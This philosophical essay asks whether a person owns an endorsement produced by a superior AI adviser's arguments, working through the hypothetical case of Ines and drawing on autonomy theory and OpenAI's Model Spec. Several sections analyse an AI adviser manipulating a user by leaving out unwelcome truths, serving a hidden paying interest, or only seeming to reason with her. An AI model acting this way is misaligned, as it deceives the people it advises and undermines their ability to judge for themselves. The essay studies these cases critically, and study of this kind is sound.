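# When a Superior Adviser Persuades by Good Arguments: Is the Resulting Endorsement One's Own?

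## Endorsement, autonomy and the case of the superior adviser

Personal autonomy is the condition of governing one's own life by one's own judgment and values. The word joins the Greek for "self" and "law", and it originally described city-states that ruled themselves. It is fairly clear who the outsiders are for a city but much less clear for a person, because the desires that might be foreign to someone are in the same head as the rest. Theories of autonomy therefore need an account of ownership, that is, of what makes an attitude truly the person's own rather than merely present in them. Brainwashing and addiction are the standard examples of what takes ownership away, and philosophers agree about these examples far more than they agree about why ownership is lost in them.

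Good advice is normally the stock example of influence that leaves a person's decision their own. A friend points out something a person had overlooked, the person changes plans, and nobody thinks the new plan belongs to the friend. This verdict is comfortable partly because the two are roughly equal, so the person can examine the argument, ask someone else, sleep on it and perhaps find the flaw. A superior adviser is far better than the person at finding, building and assessing arguments on the matter at hand, so that check may be missing even without anything resembling brainwashing. Surgeons and tax lawyers have long been superior advisers on narrow matters, but a sufficiently capable AI could be one on nearly everything, including what to do with one's life.

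### Ines and the wetland

Ines no longer needs to work, and she plans to spend the next ten years composing. She talks the plan over with an AI adviser far more capable than she is, and the adviser argues that she should restore a wetland instead. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. What Ines most wants from these ten years is to make something that goes on mattering to other people.
2. Restoring a drained wetland near her home would do that more reliably than the music she is likely to write.
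3. The wetland cannot wait ten years, and the composing can.
4. Nothing else Ines cares about outweighs all this.

By the end she wants to restore the wetland. She also approves of this desire, and if it faded overnight she would be sorry and would try to get it back. The adviser has not lied to, threatened or flattered her. The story leaves open whether she would do better with the wetland.

The premises differ in kind. Ines has some authority on the first. The second combines a forecast about water and soil with a guess about her talent. The fourth is a claim of completeness, and Ines cannot test it by reading the argument more carefully, because it depends on what the adviser left out. Independent evaluation means judging whether an argument is sound and complete without relying on the adviser who gave it. The four versions of the story differ mainly in how much of this Ines can do.

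- Case A: Ines can check the argument herself. She knows enough about land, water and her own music to test each premise and to look for missing considerations, and she would have noticed a bad step.
- Case B: She can follow each step, and each looks right to her, but she cannot judge whether the argument is sound or complete. A subtly broken version would have looked just as good.
- Case C: She accepts the conclusion on the adviser's word. There may be an excellent argument behind it, but Ines does not go through it.
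- Case D: This is like B, except that the adviser could have argued her into the opposite just as well. Had it defended the composing, she would have ended up equally convinced, and equally pleased with her conviction.

B and D can share a transcript word for word. What separates them is something the adviser could have done. (In both, the adviser at least appears to use nothing but rational persuasion, which is changing someone's attitude only by giving reasons that the person recognises and acts on.)

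None of this puts Ines's general competence in doubt. John Christman's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) describes basic autonomy as a low threshold that people pass if they can answer for what they do and speak on their own behalf. Any plausible theory has to grant it to most adults, and Ines has it in all four cases. But autonomy can also be local, relative to a single motive or trait. Addicted smokers, for example, can be autonomous in general and still be helpless about cigarettes. Ines's autonomy is uncertain only in this local sense, but the uncertainty matters because ten years are at stake.

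### What it is to endorse a desire

The vocabulary for "approving of wanting it" comes largely from "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", a 1971 paper by the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. He argued that persons differ from other creatures more in how their desires are arranged than in their intelligence. Pomona College's teaching notes on the paper set out his definitions. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as restore a wetland or compose. A person's will is whichever first-order desire moves them to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. To have a second-order volition, a person must also want that first-order desire to be their will.

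Frankfurt illustrates the difference with a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving for the drug, so as to understand it, but does not want to act on it. Ines, as a composer, might similarly have wanted to feel a conservationist's longing for the wetland only in order to write music about it. She may well still want to compose, but she has also come to want to restore the wetland, and she wants that desire to be the one that moves her.

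Frankfurt's best-known examples are addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but wants to resist it, and when he gives in, he can say with some justice that the force moving him is not his own. The wanton addict has the same craving but no view about which of his desires should move him. The willing addict is delighted with his craving. He would take the drug whatever he thought about it, so Frankfurt denies that his will is free, but holds that he takes the drug freely and of his own free will, because he wants to be moved by the desire that moves him. This case matters most for Ines because the willing addict may never have chosen his craving, yet his approval is enough to make the action his. If approval can make an action one's own when the craving behind it has a chemical cause, it ought to do at least as much for a project supported by good arguments.

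Frankfurt's topic was free will, and other writers adopted his account as a model of autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*. The most influential of them was Gerald Dworkin, who developed a similar view during the 1970s. One of his examples, in the introductory philosophy book *Exotic Journeys*, concerns a man who wants to learn to ski. The man thinks this is a simple desire, or perhaps a wish to test his courage. Then he realizes that he envies a brother who always excelled at sports. He can now wish that envy did not motivate him, or he can reaffirm the desire. For Dworkin, autonomy lies in this reflection on the desire. It does not require choosing one's desires from scratch, which nobody does because upbringing and biology have already shaped them.

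Dworkin calls a favourable second look "identification", but the term is ambiguous. Christman's survey of this literature, *Constructing the Inner Citadel* (1988), notes that identifying with a desire might mean only acknowledging that one has it, in which case people identify even with desires they are merely stuck with. Or it might mean approving of the desire, in which case nobody could autonomously have a desire they disapprove of, and a fully autonomous person would have to be perfect in their own eyes. "Endorsement" is ambiguous too. Killmister's *The Woody Allen Puzzle* lists theories on which it is a second-order desire, or taking the motive to be a reason for action, or just not being alienated from it. Here it means approving, on reflection, of a desire, value or project one has. Ines passes on any of these readings, so a looser or stricter definition would not show what, if anything,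 is wrong with her endorsement.

Endorsement alone may still not be enough, because someone else may have produced the endorsing attitude too. In his examples, Frankfurt uses a higher-order attitude to assess a person's desires but does not discuss where that attitude came from. Ines's adviser gave her the desire to restore the wetland and, by persuading her of what her ten years are for, also gave her the standard by which she approves of that desire. If asked whether she really wants this, she will sincerely say yes, but she would also say yes after hypnosis. Buss and Westlund point out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) that if autonomy depends only on whether a person's attitudes cohere, the origin of her higher-order attitudes is irrelevant, and she may count as governing herself even if brainwashers compelled her to approve of a motive. Theories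 of this kind also give the same verdict in Cases A to D, since Ines's desire and her approval of it match equally well in all four. It may be right to judge all four cases alike, but the match by itself is poor evidence for doing so, because brainwashing can produce it too.

Adding another layer of approval does not solve this problem. If the endorsing attitude has to be autonomous, it seems to need endorsement from a third level, which needs a fourth, and so on. Frankfurt first answered that a decisive commitment ends the regress. Gary Watson replied in 1975 that this was arbitrary, and Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, records that Frankfurt came to agree that the notion was "terribly obscure". In 1987 Frankfurt revised his account, saying that an endorsement is decisive if the person makes it without reservation, in the belief that no further accurate inquiry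 would require a change of mind. Christman objects that a hypnotist could instruct the person to keep identifying with the desire, even after learning of the hypnosis.

A superior adviser poses a problem for the repair even without hypnosis. In Case B, the adviser, who is much better at inquiry than Ines, has answered every doubt she could think of, so she may well believe that no further accurate inquiry would change her mind. Her lack of reservations probably owes as much to the adviser's skill as to the merits of the wetland.

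It would be a mistake to conclude that whatever another person helped to produce in someone is not theirs. Very little would be left, and teaching would count as theft. Dworkin's way between the two errors is a second condition. In the full formula of Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, a person is autonomous if he identifies with his desires, goals and values, provided that no influence has made the process of identification alien to him. He calls the proviso procedural independence, and says that spelling it out means distinguishing influences that subvert people's reflective and critical faculties from influences that improve them. (He later dropped the demand for actual identification and asked only for the capacity to raise the question. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, objects that a capacity nobody exercises gives no real control over a life. Ines has the capacity and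 uses it, so the change does not help with her.)

The smoking example in *Exotic Journeys* illustrates the proviso. A man who gives up cigarettes because he learns that they are harmful has had his faculties improved. If the government and the cigarette industry purposely withheld that information, a smoker's contented identification with the wish to smoke may no longer be his own. Ines's adviser need not be withholding anything, but in Case B she could not detect it if it were, because she cannot tell a complete argument from one with a consideration missing. In Case A the argument clearly improves her faculties, or at least gives them more to work with. In Case B her faculties are intact and she uses them fully, but they do not determine whether she ends up with a good argument or a bad one. Dworkin's formula does not settle whether her endorsement is then her own. Anderson's *Disputing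 Autonomy* (2008) sorts hierarchical theories into structural ones, such as Frankfurt's, and procedural ones, such as Dworkin's, according to how they respond to the regress. Rival theories of ownership look instead to a person's history, responsiveness to reasons or relations with others.

### Wronging, ownership and warrant

Ines's case raises three separate questions: whether the adviser wronged her, whether the endorsement is hers, and whether it is warranted, meaning that she has good grounds for it. Answering one does not settle the others. Someone defending the adviser might conflate them by arguing that it only gave Ines reasons, so the project is her own, and so she is right to get on with it.

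A person can be wronged by the way someone influences her and still own the resulting attitude. Christman, drawing on the philosopher Thomas Hill, separates autonomy as a psychological condition from autonomy as a right against certain kinds of treatment. In Christman's example, parents keep pre-empting their adolescent daughter's choices by secretly buying her clothes or a car and then surprising her. They leave her ability to examine her own tastes intact, but they wrong her by treating her as if she could not do it adequately herself, even if she loves the car and is glad that she does. An adviser could wrong Ines in the same way even in Case A, for example by pressing the wetland on her unasked because it assumed she could not think sensibly about her own decade.

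Ownership without warrant is more familiar. Buss and Westlund use Othello, who kills his wife Desdemona over an infidelity that never happened. He aims to do what he has good reason to do and fails, but he is still the author of the killing. They think this would be true even if he had been too jealous or too vain to take in the evidence. Iago's deception of Othello complicates the example a little. In a cleaner one, Ines's original plan to compose rests on a wild overestimate of her talent that she reached without anyone's help, and the plan is still hers despite being badly grounded.

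Warrant without ownership takes some science fiction. Buss and Westlund raise the possibility of someone manipulating a person's brain so that each of her endorsements is highly responsive to reasons. Say a surgeon does this to Ines overnight, without her consent. She wakes up wanting to restore the wetland, can explain why, has the facts right, and would drop the idea if they changed. Her grounds are good, but it is natural to say that the surgeon, and not Ines, chose the project. (Some will resist. If responsiveness to reasons is what makes an attitude one's own, the surgeon has given her a project of her own, by an outrageous method.)

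Ownership also differs from moral responsibility. The two are easy to confuse because the unwilling addict lacks both. He isn't responsible for taking the drug, and the desire that moves him isn't truly his. Scanlon, discussing this example, points out that a desire might be truly part of someone because of its role in their life or its relation to their other desires, and not because they freely adopted it. If so, a desire can become someone's own well after they acquire it. The wetland might not be Ines's project in the week after the conversation, but might become hers by the sixth year, once she has friends there and opinions about sluice gates.

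The four cases raise the three questions to different degrees. The most obvious difference between A and B is in Ines's grounds, since in B she can no longer vouch for the argument. In C her grounds could be excellent, if the adviser has a long record of being right about such things, and the doubt is more about whether a project she adopted on somebody's word is hers. D is harder to judge. The adviser treats Ines exactly as it does in B, and its ability to argue the other side does not wrong her, just as a barrister's does not wrong a jury. But if it could have made her just as sure of the opposite, it is hard to see how her confidence is evidence about the wetland.

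## What rational persuasion is and where manipulation begins

In none of the four cases does Ines's adviser threaten, lie or flatter, so it is natural to say that it used only rational persuasion. Philosophers often present rational persuasion as the innocent contrast to manipulation and coercion, and they usually leave it undefined. Two Oxford philosophers, Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, do define it. On their account, an adviser rationally persuades someone to adopt an attitude if:

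1. the adviser brings it about that she adopts the attitude;
2. the adviser does this only by giving her reasons for adopting it;
3. she adopts it on the basis of recognising at least some of those reasons;
4. the adviser intends all of this.

Mitchell and Douglas claim that any influence meeting all four conditions is rational persuasion. They find it plausible that all four are also necessary, but they do not rely on this, since they only want to identify core cases that nobody would dispute. An influence that fails a condition may still be a less central kind of rational persuasion.

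### What the conditions exclude

The first condition just requires success. If Ines hears the whole argument and goes on composing, nobody has persuaded her of anything.

The requirement to use only reasons excludes much more, including hypnosis, direct stimulation of the brain, threats and bribes. A bribe gives someone a reason in one sense, but the briber has created that reason, and it makes having the attitude worthwhile without supporting the attitude itself. If the adviser offered Ines a large sum to prefer the wetland, she would have a good reason to try, but she would have learned nothing about wetlands.

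Mitchell and Douglas also use "reason" in an objective sense, for a fact that actually counts in favour of the attitude. Someone who passes off a glass of poison as water has not given anyone a reason to drink it. The persuader must also state the fact openly. A video of people smoking, with split-second pictures of damaged lungs hidden in it, presents a genuine reason to quit, but Mitchell and Douglas do not count this as giving the reason.

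An awkward consequence of the objective sense is that Ines, in Case B, cannot tell whether she was rationally persuaded. Suppose her adviser made an honest mistake about the water table. Then its claim that the wetland would last was not a reason, and an adviser that relied on that claim did not persuade her only by giving reasons. Ines could not have detected the mistake.

Mitchell and Douglas treat testimony more generously. When a known expert in meteorology says that it will rain tomorrow, her statement is itself new evidence for rain, and they think it plausible that she is engaging in rational persuasion. An expert's word can therefore be a reason for belief even for a listener who knows nothing about pressure systems. This matters for Case C, where Ines has only the adviser's word.

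Mitchell and Douglas illustrate the third condition with a phone call. The caller urges a woman to buy a new phone because her old one is insecure and may leak her personal data. She doesn't care about privacy, but while listening she notices how poor the sound is and decides that she would be better off with a new phone. The caller's reason-giving caused her decision, but she did not decide on the basis of the reasons given, so this is not rational persuasion. Similarly, if Ines warmed to the wetland because she enjoyed the conversation, she would not have been rationally persuaded, however good the premises were. Mitchell and Douglas do not try to explain what it takes to adopt an attitude "on the basis of" a reason. Philosophers have long struggled to say which causal routes from a reason to an attitude are the right kind, and the definition assumes that there is an answer.

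The fourth condition separates persuading from saying something that happens to persuade. It does not require bias. For example, a climate expert can set out the evidence on both sides even-handedly for a sceptic, expecting the evidence to persuade them. Whether an AI system intends anything is disputed, but the answer matters little for Ines. If her adviser has no intentions, it falls outside this definition, but she still has a new ten-year plan and an argument she cannot check.

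### Noticing a reason and weighing it

"Recognising" a reason can mean noticing it or weighing it. In this discussion, someone notices a reason when she sees a consideration, takes it to count in favour of the conclusion, and is moved by it. She weighs it when she sees how strongly it supports the conclusion, given whatever else bears on the matter. A juror can notice that a red van like the defendant's stood near the scene but be unable to weigh that evidence because she has no idea whether the town has three red vans or three hundred.

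The wording of the definition suits noticing better, since it asks only that the person recognise some of the reasons and leaves their strength out. Other definitions lean towards weighing. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, describe rational persuasion as offering people reasons "they can think about and evaluate", though they do not specify how well people have to be able to evaluate them. The four cases come out differently on the two readings:

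| Case | Does Ines notice the reasons? | Does she weigh them? |
|---|---|---|
| A: can check the argument | Yes | Yes |
| B: can follow but not check it | Yes | Only in part |
| C: takes the adviser's word | She notices the adviser's word, but not the reasons behind it | She can weigh the adviser's word if she knows its record |
| D: could have been argued into the opposite | Yes | No |

In Case B, Ines can weigh only part of the argument. She can judge how much making something lasting matters to her, but not how much weight a forecast about soil and water deserves, and the claim that nothing else outweighs all this gives her very little to assess. Her impression of the argument's strength may be accurate, but a subtly flawed argument would have left her with the same impression, so any accuracy is mostly due to the adviser.

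If Ines knows in Case C that the adviser has been right in nineteen out of twenty comparable matters, she can judge roughly how much weight to give its word. She is then weighing her one reason better than she weighs the argument in Case B, even though she has read and followed every step of that argument. This is because she can check a track record but not the argument's soundness. Track records on what to do with one's life are hard to come by, however. The meteorologist's word also supports only a belief, that it will rain. Ines has to get from believing that the wetland is the better choice to wanting it and approving of wanting it, and it is less clear that anyone's word can bring her to do that.

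Case D meets all four conditions on the noticing reading. The conversation that never took place would meet them too, since there are surely genuine facts in favour of composing. The definition concerns only the exchange that actually happens, so it cannot separate D from B. The weighing reading does better, because the reasons for and against the wetland are the same whichever side the adviser takes, and they cannot favour both projects at once. If Ines would have been equally convinced either way, at least one of the two convictions would have been out of proportion to the reasons.

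The definition should probably still be read as requiring only noticing. If rational persuasion required weighing, it would be rare. Patients who accept a surgeon's argument for operating can seldom weigh it, yet it would be strange to deny that the surgeon persuaded them rationally. But if noticing is enough, meeting the definition shows little about whether a person could have caught an error. Someone who defends the adviser by pointing out that it only gave Ines reasons is right in the noticing sense. People take comfort from this because they conclude that she made up her own mind on the merits, but that conclusion holds only if she weighed the reasons.

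### Manipulation without a false word

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, following Robert Noggle, list three main proposals: influence that circumvents rational deliberation, pressure that stops short of coercion, and trickery. Ines's adviser does not send subliminal messages or penalize her for refusing, so trickery is the main concern. The difficult case is an adviser who tells no lies but chooses which truths to tell. With enough truths to choose from, such an adviser can build a misleading case for almost anything.

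Suppose the adviser tells Ines only true things but doesn't mention that several restored wetlands in her region dried out within twenty years. It knows that they did, but it believes the cause was a design she would not use and expects the news to frighten her anyway.

According to Mitchell and Douglas, Noggle himself holds that manipulation always induces a mistake. The manipulator gets someone to adopt an inappropriate mental state, or to respond to a reason out of proportion to its weight. Mitchell and Douglas give their own example of how true statements can do this. Daphne knows that the shop round the corner is unexpectedly closed and wants Charles to think it is open. She tells him that it normally opens at this hour, that the sign in the window lists this hour, that today is a weekday, and that none of the regular customers he has talked to mentioned a closure. Each of these facts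 is evidence that the shop is open. Daphne meets all four conditions for rational persuasion, yet Charles ends up with the false belief she intended.

Whether the adviser's silence about the dried-out wetlands leads Ines into a mistake depends on why they dried out. If the old design really was to blame, her estimate of her own wetland's prospects may be about right, and perhaps more accurate than if she had heard about the failures and panicked. If the adviser is wrong about the design, Ines is overconfident. Even if the adviser is right, someone might insist that Ines is mistaken in believing she has heard everything relevant. That seems fair, but it makes the view very broad, since almost everyone who listens to an argument makes that mistake. And inducing a mistake cannot be sufficient for manipulation, or every honest adviser who got something wrong would be a manipulator.

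Moti Gorin's cases shift attention from the listener to the speaker's motives. In one that Mitchell and Douglas retell, a politician finds out what most voters want, gives them arguments and promises to match, and cares about none of it except as a way into office. Once elected, he keeps every promise, because he wants a second term. The arguments may be good ones and the voters get what he told them they would get. He misleads them only about his own values, beliefs and intentions. (Noggle could reply that this too is a mistake, just not one about the policies, so the example doesn't clearly refute his view.)

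An adviser could treat Ines the same way, selecting considerations because they work on her and using sound ones only because those happened to work best. On this view, whether the adviser manipulates Ines depends on why it left out the failures. If it honestly thought them irrelevant, it is not much like Gorin's politician. If it left them out because a land trust pays it for each person it persuades, it does resemble the politician, even if the old design caused the failures and the wetland is a very good idea. The same question arises in Case D. The adviser's ability to argue for either project is harmless in itself, but it leaves Ines wondering why the adviser chose this one.

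*Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey 2023) covers almost exactly the case of the adviser who leaves out the failures. In what Breakey calls "rational manipulation", a persuader tries to convince someone of a thesis that the persuader sincerely believes is true and justified, but deliberately withholds true information that the listener might take as important evidence against it. The persuader fears that the information will mislead the listener, who has no compelling reason to expect such silence. In Breakey's example, Anna defends abortion rights to Bob but avoids certain facts about fetal development because, although she accepts them, she thinks Bob would draw the wrong conclusion from them.

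Leaving things out does not by itself make persuasion manipulative. Breakey allows persuaders to put their best points first and to run out of time, and he does not require them to search their memories for objections. Lack of time is a weaker excuse in long or repeated conversations, and burying a fact in the fine print in order to suppress it counts as suppression. An AI adviser that will talk to Ines at any hour for months can hardly claim lack of time, but it still has to select, because her patience is limited and it knows ten thousand relevant facts. On Breakey's account, skipping the dried-out wetlands was manipulative if the adviser did it to protect her from her own reaction to them, but not if the aim was to save her time.

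The listener's expectations matter as well. Jurors know that rules of evidence keep some information from them, customers know that salespeople are trying to sell, and nobody expects candour from an opponent in a quarrel. Breakey finds the case of doctors less clear. A patient can expect a doctor to stick to medical science, but the doctor also needs her informed consent, which gives her grounds to expect to be told anything the doctor thinks she would find relevant. Expectations are similarly unclear when someone buys a car from a best friend. An AI that Ines consults about her own life seems closer to the doctor or the friend than to the salesperson, unless it has announced that it will argue for one side.

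On these assumptions, the adviser who keeps quiet about the failures is a rational manipulator, even if it is right about the design. Breakey's account and Noggle's differ on this case. Breakey objects that such silence fails a "sunlight test", because it works only as long as the listener does not know about it. He adds that reasoning better than someone else does not give one the right to rule over that person's thoughts. He also points out that the resulting belief is fragile. If a neighbour mentions the dried-out wetlands in Ines's third year, she will have no answer ready and may start to wonder what else the adviser left out.

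Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator steers someone's decision by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides, and she is not aware of this and could not easily become aware of it. The deliberate omission plausibly qualifies. It is less clear whether Ines's inability to check the argument is also a weakness of this kind. If it is, every superior adviser is close to being a manipulator. The requirement that the weakness be exploited helps here, because an honest adviser in Case B does not need Ines to be unable to check, and would be glad if she learned enough to do so, whereas Daphne needs Charles not to walk round the corner.

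So Case B is not manipulation on any of these accounts in its plain form, where the adviser is right and sincere and does not try to sway Ines by withholding anything. Ines cannot tell this version from the one with the land trust.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

AI developers have had to take a position on some of this in deciding how their models should talk to people. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes how it wants its models to behave in a published Model Spec. In an earlier version, OpenAI (2025) undertook not to let anyone use its models for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. It revised the document on 29 October 2026, announcing the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, and organised the guidance around five values. OpenAI treats the first, faithfulness to what people intend, as the foundation. The others are limiting harm, being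 honest and transparent, supporting human agency and acting with care. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red lines unchanged.

Two of the five values are directly relevant to Ines's case. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises honesty and transparency as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The model should also approach questions objectively by default. According to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), it may take a side when someone asks it to, but it should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

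The most relevant passage, which Mowshowitz quotes, is about the gap between what people ask for and what they would want on reflection. OpenAI does not want a model that follows instructions only literally. But it warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgment with its own, "risking paternalism or worse". The model should consider how the person might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more slowly. It can raise these things and help the person reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what the person will conclude as a decision they have already made. OpenAI's example is someone who might later regret sending an angry email.

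This would change how Ines's conversation begins. An adviser that followed the Spec would probably not try to win her over to the wetland unless she asked for the case in its favour. It could still mention the wetland as something she had overlooked, and with a superior adviser a well-chosen mention may be enough to persuade her. The email is also an easy example, a version of Case A, because once someone points out the likely regret, the sender can judge the point unaided. Mowshowitz's main complaint about the revision is that many of its new examples have overdetermined answers and so fail to teach a model what to do in difficult cases, and the email seems open to the same complaint.

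Tests of disclosure, respect for a person's reason, and support for her agency do not settle Case B. Breakey's sunlight test is a disclosure test, and the honest adviser passes it easily. The adviser can tell Ines what it is arguing for and why, and even warn her that she cannot check the forecast. But she also has to trust its claim that it has left out nothing important. A rule against bypassing her reason helps only if it is clear what engaging her reason requires. The adviser in Case B engages it fully if noticing the reasons is enough, but only partly if she must also weigh them.

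OpenAI's agency standard is more promising because it mentions understanding. An adviser that took this seriously might teach Ines some hydrology, or send her to an ecologist who has never heard of the adviser, and so move her some way from Case B towards Case A. The phrase "understand, choose and act for themselves" leaves open how far the adviser has to go, because it could describe someone who follows an argument or someone who can tell whether it is any good. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution Anthropic has written for its Claude models, which puts more weight on character and virtue. But an adviser of excellent character could still leave Ines in Case B, where she has no way to check the argument.

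Models do not always follow these documents. Constantin reports that OpenAI concedes its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) audited 16 earlier models from six developers by generating test prompts for each guideline and having AI models judge the answers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 complied with OpenAI's own specification 79% of the time on average, and did worse on some important guidelines, including the one on avoiding political manipulation. The scores are rough because the judges sometimes read a guideline too literally. For example, they marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR in an emergency because the guideline called for disclaimers and generic advice.

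Because the adviser is permitted to take a side on request, Ines can ask it for the best case for composing. If she finds that case as convincing as the case for the wetland, she has learned that she is in Case D, or very near it. If she finds it weak, she has learned less, because an adviser set on the wetland could argue for composing badly on purpose, and she would be no better at spotting that.

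## The Kantian argument that influence through reasons respects autonomy

People who defend the adviser by saying that it only gave Ines reasons are relying on an argument that philosophers associate with Immanuel Kant (1724–1804). Written out, it goes like this:

1. People govern themselves when they settle what to believe, want and do by recognising reasons.
2. Rational persuasion changes a person's mind only through her own recognition of reasons.
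3. So someone who changes her mind through rational persuasion settles the matter herself and remains the author of the change.
4. An influence that leaves a person the author of her changes of mind respects her autonomy.
5. So rational persuasion respects autonomy.

Kant did not put the argument this way. By autonomy he meant the capacity of a rational will to give itself the moral law, which has little to do with personal decisions such as choosing between music and wetlands. But he held that reason must regard itself as the author of its own principles, and that people who knowingly let something outside their reason direct a judgment cannot credit that judgment to their reason. Later Kantians extend this to personal decisions. The extension explains why it is normally acceptable to argue with people but not to drug them into agreement. *The Right to Mental Autonomy*, for example, analyses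 that right as a right to form attitudes in light of reasons, which protects people against drugs but not against arguments.

The third step is about ownership and the fifth is about how the adviser treats Ines. Kantians have written far more about the treatment.

### Treating people as ends

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant states that one should treat humanity, in oneself or in anyone else, always as an end and never merely as a means. Philosophers now call this the formula of humanity. One of his examples is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he will not. The lender cannot agree to this because he does not know the promise is false. Using people is wrong when they have no chance to agree to how they are used. Someone who buys bread also uses the baker, but this is not wrong, because the baker can agree to the sale.

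In *Between Consenting Adults* (1985), Onora O'Neill tests how we treat another person by asking whether that person could have consented or refused, not whether they did or whether an ideally rational person would have. Deception and coercion fail because they take that possibility away. O'Neill also wants the possibility to be genuine for the people actually involved, whose powers of reasoning are limited. Christine Korsgaard proposes a similar test in *The Right to Lie* (1986). An action fails her test if it works only because the other person doesn't know what is going on or has no power over it. On her reading of Kant, a liar uses another person's reason as a tool.

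An honest adviser seems to pass both tests, since it is open about what it is doing and Ines can leave. Case D is less clear, because at least one of the adviser's two possible arguments would have persuaded her only because she failed to see what was wrong with it. That comes close to what Korsgaard forbids, although an adviser that sincerely believed its argument would not be exploiting Ines's weakness on purpose.

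### Reasoning with someone and managing them

P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) contrasts two ways of dealing with people. In ordinary relationships, people resent, thank, forgive and argue with one another. They can also take what he calls the objective attitude and see someone as a problem to manage or a case to treat, as a doctor might see a delusional patient. Strawson says that a person who takes a wholly objective attitude toward someone can talk to them, and even negotiate with them, but can only pretend to reason with them.

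Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, uses the contrast to criticize people who hold back from arguing. A professor on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation talks to a pregnant waitress who plans to refuse all vaccines for her child. He has the full case for vaccination ready, but he decides that she is incapable of weighing it and says nothing. Galley thinks the professor's silence insults her.

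A superior adviser could make the same mistake about Ines, and with better grounds than the professor has. But Strawson's remark about pretending to reason suggests an opposite danger. If the adviser can predict which of forty true considerations will move Ines, and in what order, it could appear to reason with her while treating her as something to control, and nobody could tell from the transcript.

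Rini (2018), in *Abortion, Ultrasound, and Moral Persuasion*, explains in more detail what is respectful about arguing. In Rini's example, Alana wants Bradley to leave a tip despite terrible service. She could point a pistol at him under the table, in which case she would not care what he thought. She could simply say that people ought to tip and hope that her opinion sways him. Or she could point out that waiters' pay assumes tips and that the chef may have caused the delays. Rini counts only this last option as persuasion, which means sincerely giving reasons to change someone's view and not just their behaviour. If Bradley then miscounted his coins and left a decent tip by accident, Alana would still be dissatisfied, because she also wants him to judge that he should tip.

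Rini describes this as appealing to Bradley "as a user of reasons". It is a form of what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, which means giving a person authority in one's dealings with them, whatever their merits. A superior adviser can therefore respect Ines in this way even if it doesn't think she is good at hydrology.

Still, the account does not fit Ines perfectly. Rini is concerned with moral reasons, which are meant to apply to everyone in the same situation. If two people disagree about whether to order the chicken or the fish, neither needs to care how the other is persuaded. The choice between a wetland and ten years of music seems to fall between these two kinds of case. Rini also expects the listener to understand the reasons and sincerely evaluate them. Bradley fails to do this if he grumbles that it is all rubbish and puts down some cash to keep Alana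 happy. In Case B, Ines evaluates the reasons as sincerely as anyone could, but she does not do it very well.

Persuasion in Rini's sense also requires the persuader to be sincere. *Sophistry on steroids?* (McKenna, 2025) assumes that AI systems have no beliefs and compares them to the sophists of ancient Greece, "arguers for hire" who will argue for a conclusion without endorsing it. If that is right, an AI adviser cannot persuade anyone in Rini's sense, and any respect for Ines has to come from the people who built it. This lack of respect from the adviser itself matters less to whether Ines's endorsement is her own, since people make up their own minds with the help of books, which have no respect for their readers either.

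The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas writes of the "unforced force" of the better argument. He imagines an idealised discussion in which anyone may take part, question any claim and raise any consideration, and nobody is under pressure. Only the quality of the arguments can then explain an agreement. Stevens and Casey (2025), in *Asking before Arguing?*, cite him as part of an apparent consensus among scholars of argument and democracy that arguing with someone respects their autonomy.

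Ines may question anything she likes, but that permission is worth little if she cannot find the objections. In Case B, she is moved by the argument that seems better to her, whether or not it is. Stevens (2019), in *The roles we make others take*, proposes that arguers should not push people into roles they cannot effectively play. An adviser that sets out its case and then waits for Ines to criticise it may be pushing her into such a role.

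### How much of the work Ines's recognition does

Given the conditions that Mitchell and Douglas set, it is true by definition that rational persuasion works only through someone's recognition of reasons. But the definition does not settle whether any particular conversation was rational persuasion. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, points out that a message can be full of arguments and succeed because its conclusion suits the listener's politics. Her values can also tilt the weighing itself, so that she does respond to the argument but gives it more weight than she otherwise would. (The reverse happens too. McKenna thinks that conservatives can be perfectly rational in taking climate change more seriously after someone presents it as an opening for business innovation, because the framing removes something that had kept them from appreciating the evidence.)

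The adviser's credibility also complicates Ines's case. People can assess some arguments by their content alone, but McKenna notes in the essay on AI that the best way to evaluate an empirical claim is often to evaluate whoever is making it. Ines probably accepts the forecast about soil and water this way. She follows the argument and believes its premises, some of them because the adviser said so. She did change her mind by recognizing reasons, but her recognition of them depended partly on the adviser.

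### Kant on borrowed understanding

Kant thought it mattered whose understanding people use when they govern themselves by recognising reasons. His 1784 essay *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* defines immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without another's guidance. Immaturity is convenient, he writes, because a person can rely on a book for understanding, a spiritual adviser for conscience and a doctor to judge his diet, and need not think as long as he can pay.

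Case C would fit on this list, since Ines has an adviser choose her vocation for her. The adviser may have excellent reasons, but Ines is not using her own understanding of them. Galley reserves "blunt deference" for cases where one person tells another what to believe without expecting her to appreciate why, and holds that persuasion by definition cannot produce it. So Case C is outside the Kantian argument, unless the adviser's word is itself a reason. Mitchell and Douglas find it plausible that a known expert's word is a reason, but Kant's standard in this essay is stricter.

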